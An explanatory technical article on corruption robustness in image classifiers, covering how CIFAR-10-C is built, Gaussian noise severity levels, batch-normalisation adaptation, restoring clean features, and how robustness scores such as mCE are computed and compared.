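# Corruption robustness on CIFAR-10-C and the restoration of clean features under Gaussian noise

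## Image corruptions, classifiers and features

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Its corruption robustness is its ability to keep giving the right class when noise, blur, weather or compression has degraded the picture. People cope with such damage fairly well, but neural networks often do not. To measure this gap, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied computer-generated damage to standard test images and released the results as benchmarks. The main one, ImageNet-C, uses photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10-C uses the much smaller pictures of CIFAR-10. One of its corruptions, Gaussian noise, has a simple formula, which makes it convenient for studying how much a further step can undo the noise's effect on the numbers that a network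 computes from a picture.

### One image, from pixels to a class

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* splits them into 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, with 1,000 test images from each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The classes do not overlap, and neither automobile nor truck includes pickup trucks. On disk, each image is a row of 3,072 bytes, with 1,024 for red, followed by 1,024 for green and 1,024 for blue. Dividing each byte by 255 puts the values on a scale from 0 to 1, and all noise levels below refer to that scale.

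*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes networks for CIFAR-10 that reduce an image, such as a test image of a frog, from 3,072 numbers to 64. Preprocessing first subtracts the average training image. A convolutional layer then slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture and computes a weighted sum of the 3×3 patch at each position. This first layer has 16 filters, so it produces 16 maps of 32×32 numbers, or 16,384 numbers in total. Three stages of convolutional layers follow. The first stage keeps this size, the second produces 32 maps of 16×16 (8,192 numbers), and the third produces 64 maps of 8×8 (4,096 numbers). Between layers the network sets negative values to zero, and shortcut connections add the input of each pair of layers to its output. Finally, global average pooling replaces each of the 64 maps with its mean.

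The numbers at any of these points are features, and the last 64 form the final feature vector, h. What remains is a linear decision. For each class k the network holds a weight vector w_k and a constant b_k, and computes a score

z_k = w_k · h + b_k

The network predicts the class with the highest score. Softmax then turns the ten scores into probabilities without changing their order. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) describes a 14-layer version of the network in which the final layer, which computes the scores, has only 640 of the 174,128 weights. Nearly all the other weights are used to compute h.

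The classifier scores "frog" above "cat" when (w_frog − w_cat) · h + b_frog − b_cat is positive. Because this margin is linear in h, damage to the picture that moves h by Δ changes the margin by (w_frog − w_cat) · Δ. The differences between the ten weight vectors span at most nine of the 64 dimensions, so moving h in the other 55 does not change the predicted class. A repair can therefore bring feature vectors much closer to their undamaged positions without correcting any decisions, or move them only slightly and correct many.

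### Corruptions and average-case robustness

A corruption is a change to an image that leaves its correct label the same and is not chosen to fool a classifier. The unchanged label is an assumption, as *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer et al., 2019) states openly. This assumption is safe for mild corruption. Under enough noise, however, nobody can see the frog in a 32×32-pixel image, but the benchmark still counts "frog" as the only right answer.

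Hendrycks and Dietterich define the corruption robustness of a classifier f as

E_{c∼C} [ P_{(x,y)∼D} ( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

Here D is the source of images x with labels y, and C is a set of corruptions c, each with a frequency meant to approximate how often it occurs in the world. The inner part is the accuracy of f on images with one corruption applied, and the outer part averages that accuracy over corruptions. In practice, a fixed list of corruptions at five severity levels stands in for C, and the 10,000 test images stand in for D.

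Adversarial robustness is a worst-case measure. Ford and colleagues define it as the probability that a clean image has no misclassified point within a small distance ε. The perturbation is chosen to do the most harm to the particular classifier, so a single bad direction is enough for failure. Corruption robustness instead measures performance under typical damage, drawn without regard to the classifier, so rare bad draws have little effect on it.

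### Additive Gaussian noise

For an image x with values from 0 to 1, additive Gaussian noise produces

x̃ = x + σn, clipped to the range 0 to 1

where n contains 3,072 independent draws from the standard normal distribution, one for each colour value of each pixel. The noise level σ sets their spread. At σ = 0.1 about two thirds of the values move by less than 0.1, or some 25 steps on the original scale of 0 to 255.

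Clipping slightly reduces the picture's contrast on average. A black pixel cannot get darker, so half of the noise draws leave it unchanged and the other half brighten it, which raises its average value from 0 to about 0.4σ. White pixels darken by the same amount. After clipping, the noise is therefore zero-mean only for pixels well inside the range.

Small changes across 3,072 dimensions add up to a large distance. Before clipping, a typical noisy copy lies σ√3072 from the clean image, which is 5.54 at σ = 0.1. Ford and colleagues used this distance to connect the two kinds of robustness. Suppose a linear classifier errs on 1% of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1. Only the component of the noise that points directly toward the decision boundary can cause an error, and that component is a normal variable with standard deviation 0.1. It exceeds 0.23 in 1% of draws, so the boundary must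 lie 0.23 from the clean image, less than a twentieth of the distance to a typical noisy copy. When they compared real networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with this prediction, most test images fell close to it. A classifier can therefore be right on 99% of noisy copies and still have an error very near the clean image. A network can survive a random perturbation as long as 5.54 because almost all of it points in directions that do not affect the decision.

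Cameras produce noise of roughly this form. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues, 2026) models sensor noise as a sum of four parts. Shot noise comes from the random arrival of photons. Read noise arises when the sensor converts the collected charge to a voltage and reads it out. Banding shifts whole rows of pixels together, and quantisation noise is the rounding error from conversion to digital values. A zero-mean Gaussian is the common approximation for read noise, which appears even in total darkness, as Bhatt and Kaiser (2025) point out in *Closing the Real-to-Synthetic Gap with SNIC*.

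The other parts fit the formula less well. Shot noise grows with brightness, so Bhatt and Kaiser model the variance at a pixel as aμ + b, where μ is the brightness, a measures shot noise and b read noise. They call Gaussian noise unrealistic because it keeps only b. In very dark scenes, the noise may not even have zero mean. Mohammadi and colleagues trace the purplish tint of many night photographs to a small error in the value that the camera treats as black, which later processing multiplies by a hundred or more. Both accounts concern raw sensor data, whereas the benchmark adds its noise to finished pictures. A good result under Gaussian noise is best read as a result about a simplified model. The advantage of this model is that the experimenter knows σ, the distribution of n, and the clean image, none of which a photographer has.

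### Batch normalisation

One component of the network deserves a closer look, because it stores a description of clean training data inside the model. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced it to speed up training. A batch normalisation (BN) layer takes each feature channel (in a convolutional network, each map) and computes

x̂ = (x − mean) / √(variance + ε), then y = γx̂ + β

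The small constant ε (unrelated to the distance above) prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β along with its other weights, so it can undo the rescaling where that helps.

During training, the layer computes the mean and variance from the current mini-batch, over all its images and all positions in the map. He and colleagues used batches of 128, so each estimate for a 32×32 map uses 131,072 values. The output for one image then depends slightly on the other images in its batch. Ioffe and Szegedy considered this neither necessary nor desirable in a finished classifier, whose output should depend only on its input. At test time the layer therefore uses fixed averages gathered over the training data, so it multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another.

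Those constants suit clean images. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) argue in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* that this is a large part of why corruptions do so much harm: when a corruption changes a channel's mean and variance, the stored values no longer bring it to mean 0 and variance 1, and every later layer receives input on a scale it was not trained on. For example, if a channel has variance 1 on clean images and noise adds an independent fluctuation of variance 3, its standard deviation doubles from 1 to 2, and normalizing with the stored statistics leaves it at 2.

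The obvious remedy is to compute the mean and variance afresh on the corrupted images, which takes no labels and no retraining. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, report that this raised the accuracy of a standard 50-layer network on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.7%, and that some 32 images suffice for the estimate. With fewer images the estimate gets unreliable, so Schneider and colleagues blend it with the stored value:

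mean used = N/(N + m) × stored mean + m/(N + m) × batch mean

and likewise for the variance. Here m is the number of test images and N says how many images the stored value should count for. With N = 16 and m = 8, the stored value has two thirds of the weight.

In the imagined channel, normalizing with fresh statistics would halve the spread, returning it to 1, but would also halve the part of the signal that came from the frog. Rescaling a channel restores its range but doesn't change its signal-to-noise ratio, so it doesn't recover the individual image's original feature.

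### Clean features and where to intervene

The function g is the part of a trained network up to a chosen layer. The clean feature of a corrupted image x̃ is g(x), the output of g on the uncorrupted image x. Feature restoration is any method meant to move g(x̃) toward g(x). Because g(x) depends on the network, perfect restoration would reproduce the network's predictions on clean images, including its mistakes. The 20-layer network of He and colleagues, for example, misclassifies 8.75% of clean test images.

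A method for improving corruption robustness can change the image before it enters the network, the features inside the network, the weights while the network is in use, or the original training. The first two suit a frozen network, whose weights do not change.

| Where the method acts | What it changes | What it may use |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Pixels, ahead of a frozen network | Paired data to train a denoiser |
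| Features | Numbers at one or more layers of a frozen network | Paired data for a trained map; source statistics and a batch of test images for a statistical correction |
| Weights at test time | Some or all weights of a trained network | A batch of unlabelled test images, often with source statistics |
| Original training | All weights, before any use | Labelled clean images and corrupted copies of them |

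Fresh BN statistics are hard to place in this scheme because they alter no trained weights and act directly on features, yet adapt the model to test images as the methods in the third row do. Retraining, in the last row, is not directly comparable with the other methods because it produces a new network with new clean features. There is no longer a fixed target to restore, and success means that g(x̃) and g(x) are close together from the start.

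Paired data consist of clean images and corrupted copies of them. Anyone with the training set can easily make pairs for Gaussian noise by adding fresh noise to the images, but Mohammadi and colleagues describe collecting pairs for a real camera as expensive and laborious. The designer must also know in advance which corruption to expect. Hendrycks and Dietterich meant their benchmark to test classifiers on unfamiliar corruptions. They discourage training on the benchmark's corruptions and ask researchers who do so to state it clearly.

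Source statistics require far less data than the training images, which contain about 154 million pixel values. For the final feature vector, the mean has 64 numbers and the covariance matrix has 2,080 distinct ones. These statistics describe the clean features as a population but do not record which clean feature belongs to which noisy one.

A batch of test images provides information about the corruption if all the images share it. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a car in a sandstorm, where the same corruption affects every frame from the camera. They propose reporting results with one image available, with eight, and with the whole test set. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020) examines a drawback of using a batch, which is that each prediction depends on the other images in it. On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity level,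 increasing the batch size beyond about 100 images brought only marginal gains. Mixing corruptions within a batch made the method less effective, but even with up to 19 kinds of corruption at once, batch normalization statistics computed from the test batch gave more trustworthy probabilities than the stored ones.

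## How CIFAR-10-C is built and what its severity levels mean

CIFAR-10-C applies 19 kinds of corruption to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, each at five severity levels. The resulting 950,000 images, a total given on rbalestr-lab's documentation page *CIFAR-10-C*, are all for testing. Fifteen of the corruptions make up the main benchmark and fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital. Hendrycks and Dietterich added one more corruption to each group so that researchers could tune their methods without using the main fifteen.

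### What each corruption does

The strength of a corruption depends on image size, and YAMLE, a machine-learning code library, has separate settings for 32×32, 64×64 and ImageNet-size images. The table below gives its 32×32 settings at the lowest and highest severity levels. The motion-blur entry may not match the released images exactly, because YAMLE's programmers rewrote that routine when they adapted Hendrycks and Dietterich's code.

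| Group | Corruption | Effect on the image | Level 1 → level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | Adds an independent normal draw to every colour value | σ 0.04 → 0.10 |
| | Shot noise | Replaces each value with a random count, as if few photons had arrived | 500 → 50 photons at full brightness |
| | Impulse noise | Sets scattered colour values to 0 or 1 | 1% → 7% of values |
| | Speckle noise (extra) | Adds noise in proportion to brightness | 0.06 → 0.20 times the value |
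| Blur | Defocus blur | Averages neighbouring pixels, like a lens out of focus | disc radius 0.3 → 1.5 pixels |
| | Glass blur | Swaps neighbouring pixels at random, like frosted glass | one → two rounds of swaps |
| | Motion blur | Smears the picture along a line, like a moving camera | spread 1 → 2.5 pixels |
| | Zoom blur | Averages the picture with enlarged copies of itself | enlargement up to about 5% → 25% |
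| | Gaussian blur (extra) | Averages pixels with weights that fall off with distance | spread 0.4 → 1 pixel |
| Weather | Snow | Whitens the picture and adds streaks of flakes | weight of whitened copy 5% → 20% |
| | Frost | Overlays a photograph of ice crystals | weight of photograph 0.20 → 0.45 |
| | Fog | Adds a random cloud pattern and lowers contrast | cloud strength 0.2 → 1.5 |
| | Brightness | Lightens the picture | +0.05 → +0.30 |
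| | Spatter (extra) | Puts drops or dirt on the lens | water → mud |
| Digital | Contrast | Pulls every value toward the picture's average | keeps 75% → 15% of contrast |
| | Elastic transform | Stretches and squeezes small regions | local shifts of zero → about half a pixel |
| | Pixelate | Shrinks the picture and enlarges it again | 30 → 20 pixels a side |
| | JPEG compression | Saves the picture in a lossy format | quality 80 → 40 |
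| | Saturate (extra) | Changes the strength of the colours | times 0.3 → times 2.5 |

A higher level usually means more of the same damage, but there are exceptions. Saturate drains colour at levels 1 and 2 and intensifies it from level 3 upward. Spatter switches from water to mud at level 4. Elastic transform combines a warp of the whole picture with small local shifts, and as the level rises, the warp shrinks and the shifts grow. Defocus blur gets steadily stronger but is very slight at level 1, where each pixel's original value has about 84% of the weight in the average that replaces it. At level 5 its weight is one ninth, the same as that of each of its eight neighbours.

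### The five levels of Gaussian noise

For Gaussian noise the severity level sets a single number, σ.

| Severity level | σ in CIFAR-10-C | Typical distance from clean image | Peak signal-to-noise ratio | σ in ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 2.2 | 28.0 dB | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 3.3 | 24.4 dB | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 4.4 | 21.9 dB | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 5.0 | 20.9 dB | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 5.5 | 20.0 dB | 0.38 |

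The distance is σ√3072. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, −20 log₁₀ σ decibels, compares the noise with the largest possible pixel value, which is 1 on this scale. It makes the noise look mild because it ignores the picture's own variation. In a picture whose values have a standard deviation of 0.25, that variation is only 2.5 times as large as the noise at level 5, a ratio of 8 decibels.

Both columns ignore clipping, which shortens the distances. At level 5, clipping would reduce the distance for an entirely black picture from 5.5 to 3.9. The reduction is smaller for ordinary pictures and matters little when σ is 0.10 or below. Clipping matters more on ImageNet-C. The formula gives a distance of 147 for a 224×224 colour picture at σ = 0.38, but *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2023) reports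 a measured average of 99.3. Clipping explains much of the gap, and ImageNet-C's JPEG format, which smooths away some of the noise, may explain the rest.

The levels are unevenly spaced. σ doubles from level 1 to level 3 but rises by only a quarter from level 3 to level 5, so the top three levels lie within two decibels of each other. An average over all five levels therefore mostly reflects performance at σ between 0.08 and 0.10. The spacing also helps a repair method that assumes one fixed noise level, because a σ of 0.09 is nearly right for three of the five levels.

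ImageNet-C uses a larger σ at every level, from twice as large at level 1 to almost four times at level 5. Level 3 of CIFAR-10-C has the same σ as level 1 of ImageNet-C. The smaller σ doesn't make CIFAR-10-C an easy test, because its pictures have far fewer pixels per object for a network to average. Shrinking a noisy 224×224 picture to 32×32 by averaging 7×7 blocks combines 49 independent draws into each new value, which divides σ by seven. ImageNet-C's strongest noise then drops from 0.38 to about 0.054, between levels 1 and 2 of CIFAR-10-C. A network for large pictures can do much of this averaging in its own layers.

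The defocus blur radius, by contrast, scales roughly with image width. At level 5 the radius is 1.5 pixels in CIFAR-10-C, or 4.7% of the 32-pixel width, and 10 pixels in ImageNet-C, or 4.5% of the 224-pixel width. So no single rule converts severity levels between the two data sets.

### The same level under different corruptions

At severity level 5, three of the four noise types have the same standard deviation for a mid-grey value of 0.5. It is √(0.5/50) = 0.10 for shot noise, 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 for speckle noise, and 0.10 for Gaussian noise. Shot and speckle noise grow with brightness, while Gaussian noise is the same everywhere before clipping.

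Severity levels are not comparable between groups. Ford and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained network that scores about 95% on clean CIFAR-10 images. Averaged over the five levels, its accuracy was 94.0% under brightness and 92.2% under contrast, but only 59.3% under shot noise and 51.1% under glass blur. At the strongest contrast reduction it scored 85.7%, while an ordinarily trained ImageNet network with 75.9% clean accuracy fell to 9.7% at the same level. ImageNet is a harder task because it has 1,000 classes, but its contrast setting is also three times as harsh, keeping 5% of the contrast where CIFAR-10-C keeps 15%.

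Distance from the clean image does not put the corruptions on a common scale either. Sarkar and colleagues point out that the benchmark was not designed around any particular distance. Brightening a grey picture by 0.3 moves it 16.6 away from the original, three times as far as Gaussian noise at level 5, yet brightness harmed Ford and colleagues' network less than any other corruption. A uniform shift preserves edges and shapes, while noise of a much smaller total size disturbs every local comparison between pixels that the first layers of a network compute.

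### Why the stored files matter

The official download, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), has one array file for each corruption and a shared label file, labels.npy. Each corruption file holds 50,000 images. The first 10,000 are the test images at severity level 1, the next 10,000 are the same images at level 2, and so on up to level 5. If images and rows are numbered from zero, image i at severity level s is in row 10,000(s − 1) + i.

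This order lets a researcher studying feature restoration match every corrupted picture to its clean original in the CIFAR-10 test set, run both through a network, and measure how far the repaired feature is from the clean one. Subtracting the clean picture from the corrupted one also gives the noise, which can be used to check the σ values above.

Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly prefer testing on the stored files to regenerating the corruptions in memory, because everyone then uses identical images. For Gaussian noise, new random draws alone make little difference. With 10,000 images, they would change the accuracy at one severity level with a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point, which can reverse a close ranking but not a large gain. Software causes more trouble. When Ford and colleagues tried to regenerate the ImageNet corruptions, they could not run motion blur, snow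 or frost because they had problems installing some of the required packages. TorchUncertainty, a Python library, lists a checksum for each CIFAR-10-C file so that users can confirm they have the same data.

The file format can affect accuracy far more than the random draws do. ImageNet-C is released as lightly compressed JPEGs, so its pictures with Gaussian noise also have some compression damage. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network with Gaussian noise and tested it on Gaussian noise at level 5. It classified 57% of the pictures correctly when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% when they used the released JPEG files. In one example, its answer changed from "space shuttle", with 99% confidence, to "submarine", although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

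The averages over all five levels show how much this can distort a comparison:

| ImageNet network | Gaussian noise added in memory | Released JPEG files |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40.3% | 36.6% |
| Training with Gaussian noise | 67.5% | 40.3% |

Training with noise gained 27 percentage points by one measurement and less than 4 by the other. The network had apparently adapted to noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. JPEG compression discards fine detail in blocks of pixels, so the remaining noise is correlated within each block. Any repair fitted closely to one kind of noise, including a denoiser or a map between features, could have the same weakness.

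CIFAR-10-C avoids this problem. Its 950,000 pictures of 3,072 bytes each come to 2.92 billion bytes, which matches the 2.9-gigabyte download, so the files contain uncompressed pixel values. Ford and colleagues also note that saving the pictures in this format added no noise. The only other change is the conversion to whole numbers, because the data set uses 8-bit values, as TensorFlow's description confirms. This conversion changes each value by less than 0.004, which is a tenth of σ at level 1. Noise that a researcher generates during training is therefore almost the same as the noise in the test files.

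### The rule against training on the test corruptions

That close match makes it easy to do well on the benchmark by training on the same corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich advise against this, whether the training uses the benchmark's own images or other images with those corruptions, because the network would look more robust than it is. They cite earlier experiments in which networks fine-tuned on one type of blur failed on other types. They still allow training with cropping, mirroring and distortions outside the list, such as uniform noise, and the four extra corruptions can be used to choose settings.

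For noise, the training that is allowed differs little from the training that is discouraged. Uniform noise differs from Gaussian noise only in the shape of its distribution, and speckle noise, one of the extra corruptions, is as strong as Gaussian noise on a mid-grey pixel at level 5. Ford and colleagues left Gaussian noise out of their overall scores because they had trained on it. But they kept the similar shot noise, on which the same training had raised accuracy from 59.3% to 91.8%, so leaving out Gaussian noise did not remove the advantage of training on it.

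A denoiser or feature map trained on pairs of clean and Gaussian-noised images breaks the rule in the same way. Its result on the Gaussian noise files is still informative if the researcher says how the method was trained, because it measures how much a repair can recover when its designer knows the corruption in advance. Only the corruptions outside the noise group can test whether the repair helps with unfamiliar damage. Methods that adapt to unlabelled test images are harder to judge by this rule. Under Hendrycks and Dietterich's protocol, a network finishes training before the test begins, but these methods learn from the benchmark's images during the test. Their scores belong in a separate column from those of fixed networks.

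## How corruption robustness is scored, and what the scores can support

Testing a classifier on the 15 main corruptions of CIFAR-10-C at five severity levels produces 75 error rates, plus one for clean images. Researchers summarize these error rates in several ways, and the summary scores for a single network can differ by tens of percentage points.

### From 75 error rates to one score

Let E_{c,s} be the share of images that a network misclassifies under corruption c at severity level s, and let E_clean be its error on clean images. The simplest summary is

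average corrupted accuracy = 1 − (1/75) Σ_c Σ_s E_{c,s}

In this average, corruptions that cause many errors have the most influence. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to put easy and hard corruptions on a comparable scale, so they divide a network's errors by those of a baseline network. The corruption error (CE) for one corruption is

CE_c = Σ_s E_{c,s} / Σ_s E_{c,s}(baseline)

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE_c over the 15 corruptions. A relative version first subtracts each network's clean error, so it compares how much accuracy the two networks lose:

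relative CE_c = Σ_s (E_{c,s} − E_clean) / Σ_s (E_{c,s}(baseline) − E_clean(baseline))

Relative mCE is the average of this ratio over the corruptions. An invented example with one kind of noise shows how much the scores can differ.

| Error (%) | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Mean of levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 5 | 15 | 25 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 32 |
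| Baseline | 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 44 |

The model's mean error across the five severity levels is 32%, for an average accuracy of 68% on corrupted images. Its error at level 5 alone is 45%. The model's five errors add up to 160 and the baseline's to 220, so its corruption error is 160/220 = 72.7%. Subtracting each one's own clean error at every level leaves 135 and 170, for a relative corruption error of 79.4%. The relative score is worse because part of the model's advantage over the baseline comes from its lower error on clean images.

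The ordinary and relative scores can rank networks differently. Hendrycks and Dietterich's baseline for ImageNet-C is AlexNet, a 2012 network that scores 100% on both measures by definition. A 50-layer residual network had an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105.0%. It made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, yet lost slightly more accuracy because it started from a clean error of 23.9% instead of 43.5%. The relative score can also make a useless classifier look perfect, since one that guesses at random among ten classes is wrong 90% of the time with or without noise and so has a relative corruption error of zero.

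Both ratios also depend on the baseline. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) replaces AlexNet with a large version of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. On this scale, one smaller CLIP model has an mCE of 1.28 but a relative corruption error of 10.07. A ratio that large can arise when the baseline loses so little accuracy on corrupted images that the denominator is close to zero.

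Hendrycks and Dietterich allow any baseline, including an imaginary one that is always wrong, which makes mCE the mean error. The label "mCE" in a CIFAR-10-C paper can therefore mean either a plain error rate or a ratio to the baseline's error, and sometimes readers can tell which only from the values. For example, *AR2* (2025) lists a corruption error of 166.0% for one network under Gaussian noise, which must be a ratio because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

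### Which average a paper reports

Papers on CIFAR-10-C usually report accuracy or error averaged over 15 corruptions and five severity levels, without normalizing against a baseline, as *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) does. Others include the four extra corruptions. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) averages over all 19 at each severity level and calls such a summary standard practice.

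Work on test-time adaptation often uses severity level 5 alone. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) uses level 5 by default and puts the other levels in an appendix. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) also reports its CIFAR-10-C results at level 5.

A level-5 error is not comparable with an average over all five levels. The model in the invented example has an error of 45% at level 5 and 32% on average, with the same predictions. We also can't convert one measure to the other with a fixed correction, because a second model with errors of 28, 30, 32, 34 and 36% at levels 1 to 5 would have the same 32% average but a level-5 error of 36%.

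In *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration*, Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues (2025) tested a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They pretrained it on a large image collection and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, where it reached 98.6% accuracy on clean images. Its average accuracy over 19 corruptions was 92.9% at level 1, 86.9% at level 3 and 74.0% at level 5. The level also changes how useful a repair appears. Their adaptation method added half a percentage point at level 1 and almost five at level 5.

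### Measuring how much of a feature comes back

Accuracy shows whether a repair helped the final decision. To see whether it restored the feature, a researcher compares the repaired feature r with the clean feature h = g(x), using the known clean image x. Two common measures are

distance = ‖r − h‖

cosine similarity = (r · h) / (‖r‖ ‖h‖)

Distance is zero for perfect restoration. Dividing it by the distance before restoration gives the fraction of the displacement that remains, which makes layers of different sizes easier to compare. Mehrbod and colleagues use the mean squared error, the average of the squared distance, in their theoretical analysis. Cosine similarity is 1 when the two features point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. *Align & Invert* (2025) compares features of 100 ImageNet pictures with those of blurred and shrunken copies, using a similarity score averaged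 over image patches. The features came from DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabeled images, and those of the copies stayed close to those of the originals even when the copies looked badly degraded.

For decisions, the natural measure is the share of lost accuracy that the repair recovers:

share recovered = (A_restored − A_noisy) / (A_clean − A_noisy)

If a network classifies 95% of clean images correctly, 55% of noisy ones, and 75% of noisy ones after the repair, the repair has recovered 20 of the 40 points lost, or 50%. All three accuracies must come from the same frozen network and the same images. The measure becomes erratic when noise does little harm. If accuracy falls only from 95% to 93%, a one-point gain also counts as 50%. The measure also leaves out any accuracy the repair loses on clean images, so the repaired network's clean accuracy needs its own column.

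The final layer's output does not depend on most directions in feature space, so a smaller distance to the clean feature does not guarantee a better decision. Suppose a feature has two coordinates and the network predicts "frog" whenever the first is positive. The clean feature is (1, 0), and noise moves it to (−0.5, 4).

| Feature | Distance to clean | Cosine similarity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
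| Noisy (−0.5, 4) | 4.27 | −0.12 | wrong |
| Repair A (−0.5, 0) | 1.50 | −1.00 | wrong |
| Repair B (0.5, 4) | 4.03 | 0.12 | right |

Repair A removes 65% of the distance but leaves the answer wrong, while repair B corrects the answer despite removing only 6%. Cosine similarity favours repair B in this case, but it can also be misleading because it does not measure changes in length, which can alter a decision when the final layer adds a constant to each class score.

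Experiments on real networks have given mixed results. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, found that stable features help. They measured how much the output of each first-layer channel in an 18-layer network changed under corruption, relative to the change in the image. They then switched off either the more stable half of the channels or the less stable half, and trained a new linear classifier on clean images in each case. The network that kept the more stable channels lost less accuracy under corruption.

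When different networks are compared, the one that best preserves its features under corruption may still score lower on corrupted pictures, because its clean features were less suited to the task. *Towards Robust Semantic Correspondence* (2025) examines a task in which a model matches corresponding points in different pictures. DINOv2 preserved the structure of its features best under corruption and kept 92.25% of its clean performance, against 88.00% for the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1. But Stable Diffusion scored higher on the corrupted pictures, with 60.84% to DINOv2's 55.42%.

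The choice of layer also matters. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on clean CIFAR-10 features from 15 frozen transformers and tested them under five corruptions, including Gaussian noise. As severity rose, the best place to read the features moved toward earlier layers, and its advantage over the usual final-layer output grew. The researchers chose that place by test accuracy, so the advantage is an upper limit on what a user could expect. Even so, a large distance at the last layer does not prove that the network has lost the information everywhere.

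### When training resembles the test

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) tested whether a good average score on the benchmark predicts how well a network handles unfamiliar corruptions. They studied data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of images. Even when researchers exclude the test corruptions from training, some of the alterations they use can still resemble them. For example, superimposing several shifted copies of a picture looks much like motion blur, and networks trained that way did better on motion blur without having seen it.

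To measure such similarity, Mintun and colleagues describe each image transformation t by the average shift f(t) that it causes in the last hidden layer of an ordinary network. The minimal sample distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is then

d = min_a ‖f(a) − mean f(c)‖

where a runs over 100,000 alterations drawn from the scheme and the mean is over random versions c of the corruption. They use the minimum instead of an average because a few similar examples go a long way. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise in the mixture was almost zero.

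They next trained networks with all 512 subsets of nine simple alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, though not for brightness, the rank correlation between this distance and the test error was above 0.6, so networks trained with alterations closer to a corruption tended to have lower error on it.

For the more demanding test, Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and selected the ten most unlike the existing benchmark, while keeping the average difficulty the same for an ordinarily trained network. They called the resulting set CIFAR-10-C̄ and tested three augmentation methods on it: AutoAugment, which applies combinations of alterations found by an automatic search; AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an image; and Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise to square patches.

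| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C | Error on CIFAR-10-C̄ | Share of the gain that carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default augmentation only | 27.0% | 27.1% | – |
| AutoAugment | 19.4% | 21.0% | 80% |
| AugMix | 11.1% | 16.0% | 70% |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0% | 23.8% | 33% |

The last column divides the reduction in error on the new set by the reduction on the old one. Patch Gaussian, the method most closely tied to one kind of damage, keeps only a third of its gain. Among individual corruptions, it cut the error on blue noise, which varies sharply from pixel to pixel, from 42.9% to 9.0%, but raised the error on brown noise, which forms broader blotches, from 27.2% to 30.1%. Noise training evidently taught the network to handle little besides fine-grained noise.

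The new corruptions do not seem to be simply harder. Mintun and colleagues tested five ImageNet models that do not owe their robustness mainly to augmentation, and these showed no consistent drop. A vision transformer did better on the new set, with an error of 41.1% compared with 44.5% on the original set. The problem persists in recent work. When Yang and colleagues applied their training method to a network that already used AugMix, its mCE on ImageNet-C improved from 72.8% to 68.1%, but its mCE on the C̄ version rose from 74.8% to 75.4%.

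### Fifteen corruptions are fewer than fifteen tests

The corruptions also resemble one another, which gives some abilities extra weight in the average. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measure this by training one network on corruption c1, an identical one on c2, and a standard one on clean images only. Each network's robustness R to a corruption is its accuracy under that corruption divided by its clean accuracy. The overlap score is

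O(c1, c2) = max{ 0, ½ [ (R_{c2}^{m1} − R_{c2}^{std}) / (R_{c2}^{m2} − R_{c2}^{std}) + (R_{c1}^{m2} − R_{c1}^{std}) / (R_{c1}^{m1} − R_{c1}^{std}) ] }

where m1 and m2 are the networks trained on c1 and c2, and std is the standard network. Each fraction compares the benefit of training on the other corruption with the benefit of training on the right one. Suppose that training on Gaussian noise raises robustness to shot noise from 0.60 to 0.90, while training on shot noise itself raises it to 0.95. The fraction is 0.30/0.35, or 0.86. If the reverse direction gives the same result, the overlap score is 0.86. A score of 1 means that the corruptions are interchangeable for training, and 0 means that training on one does not help with the other.

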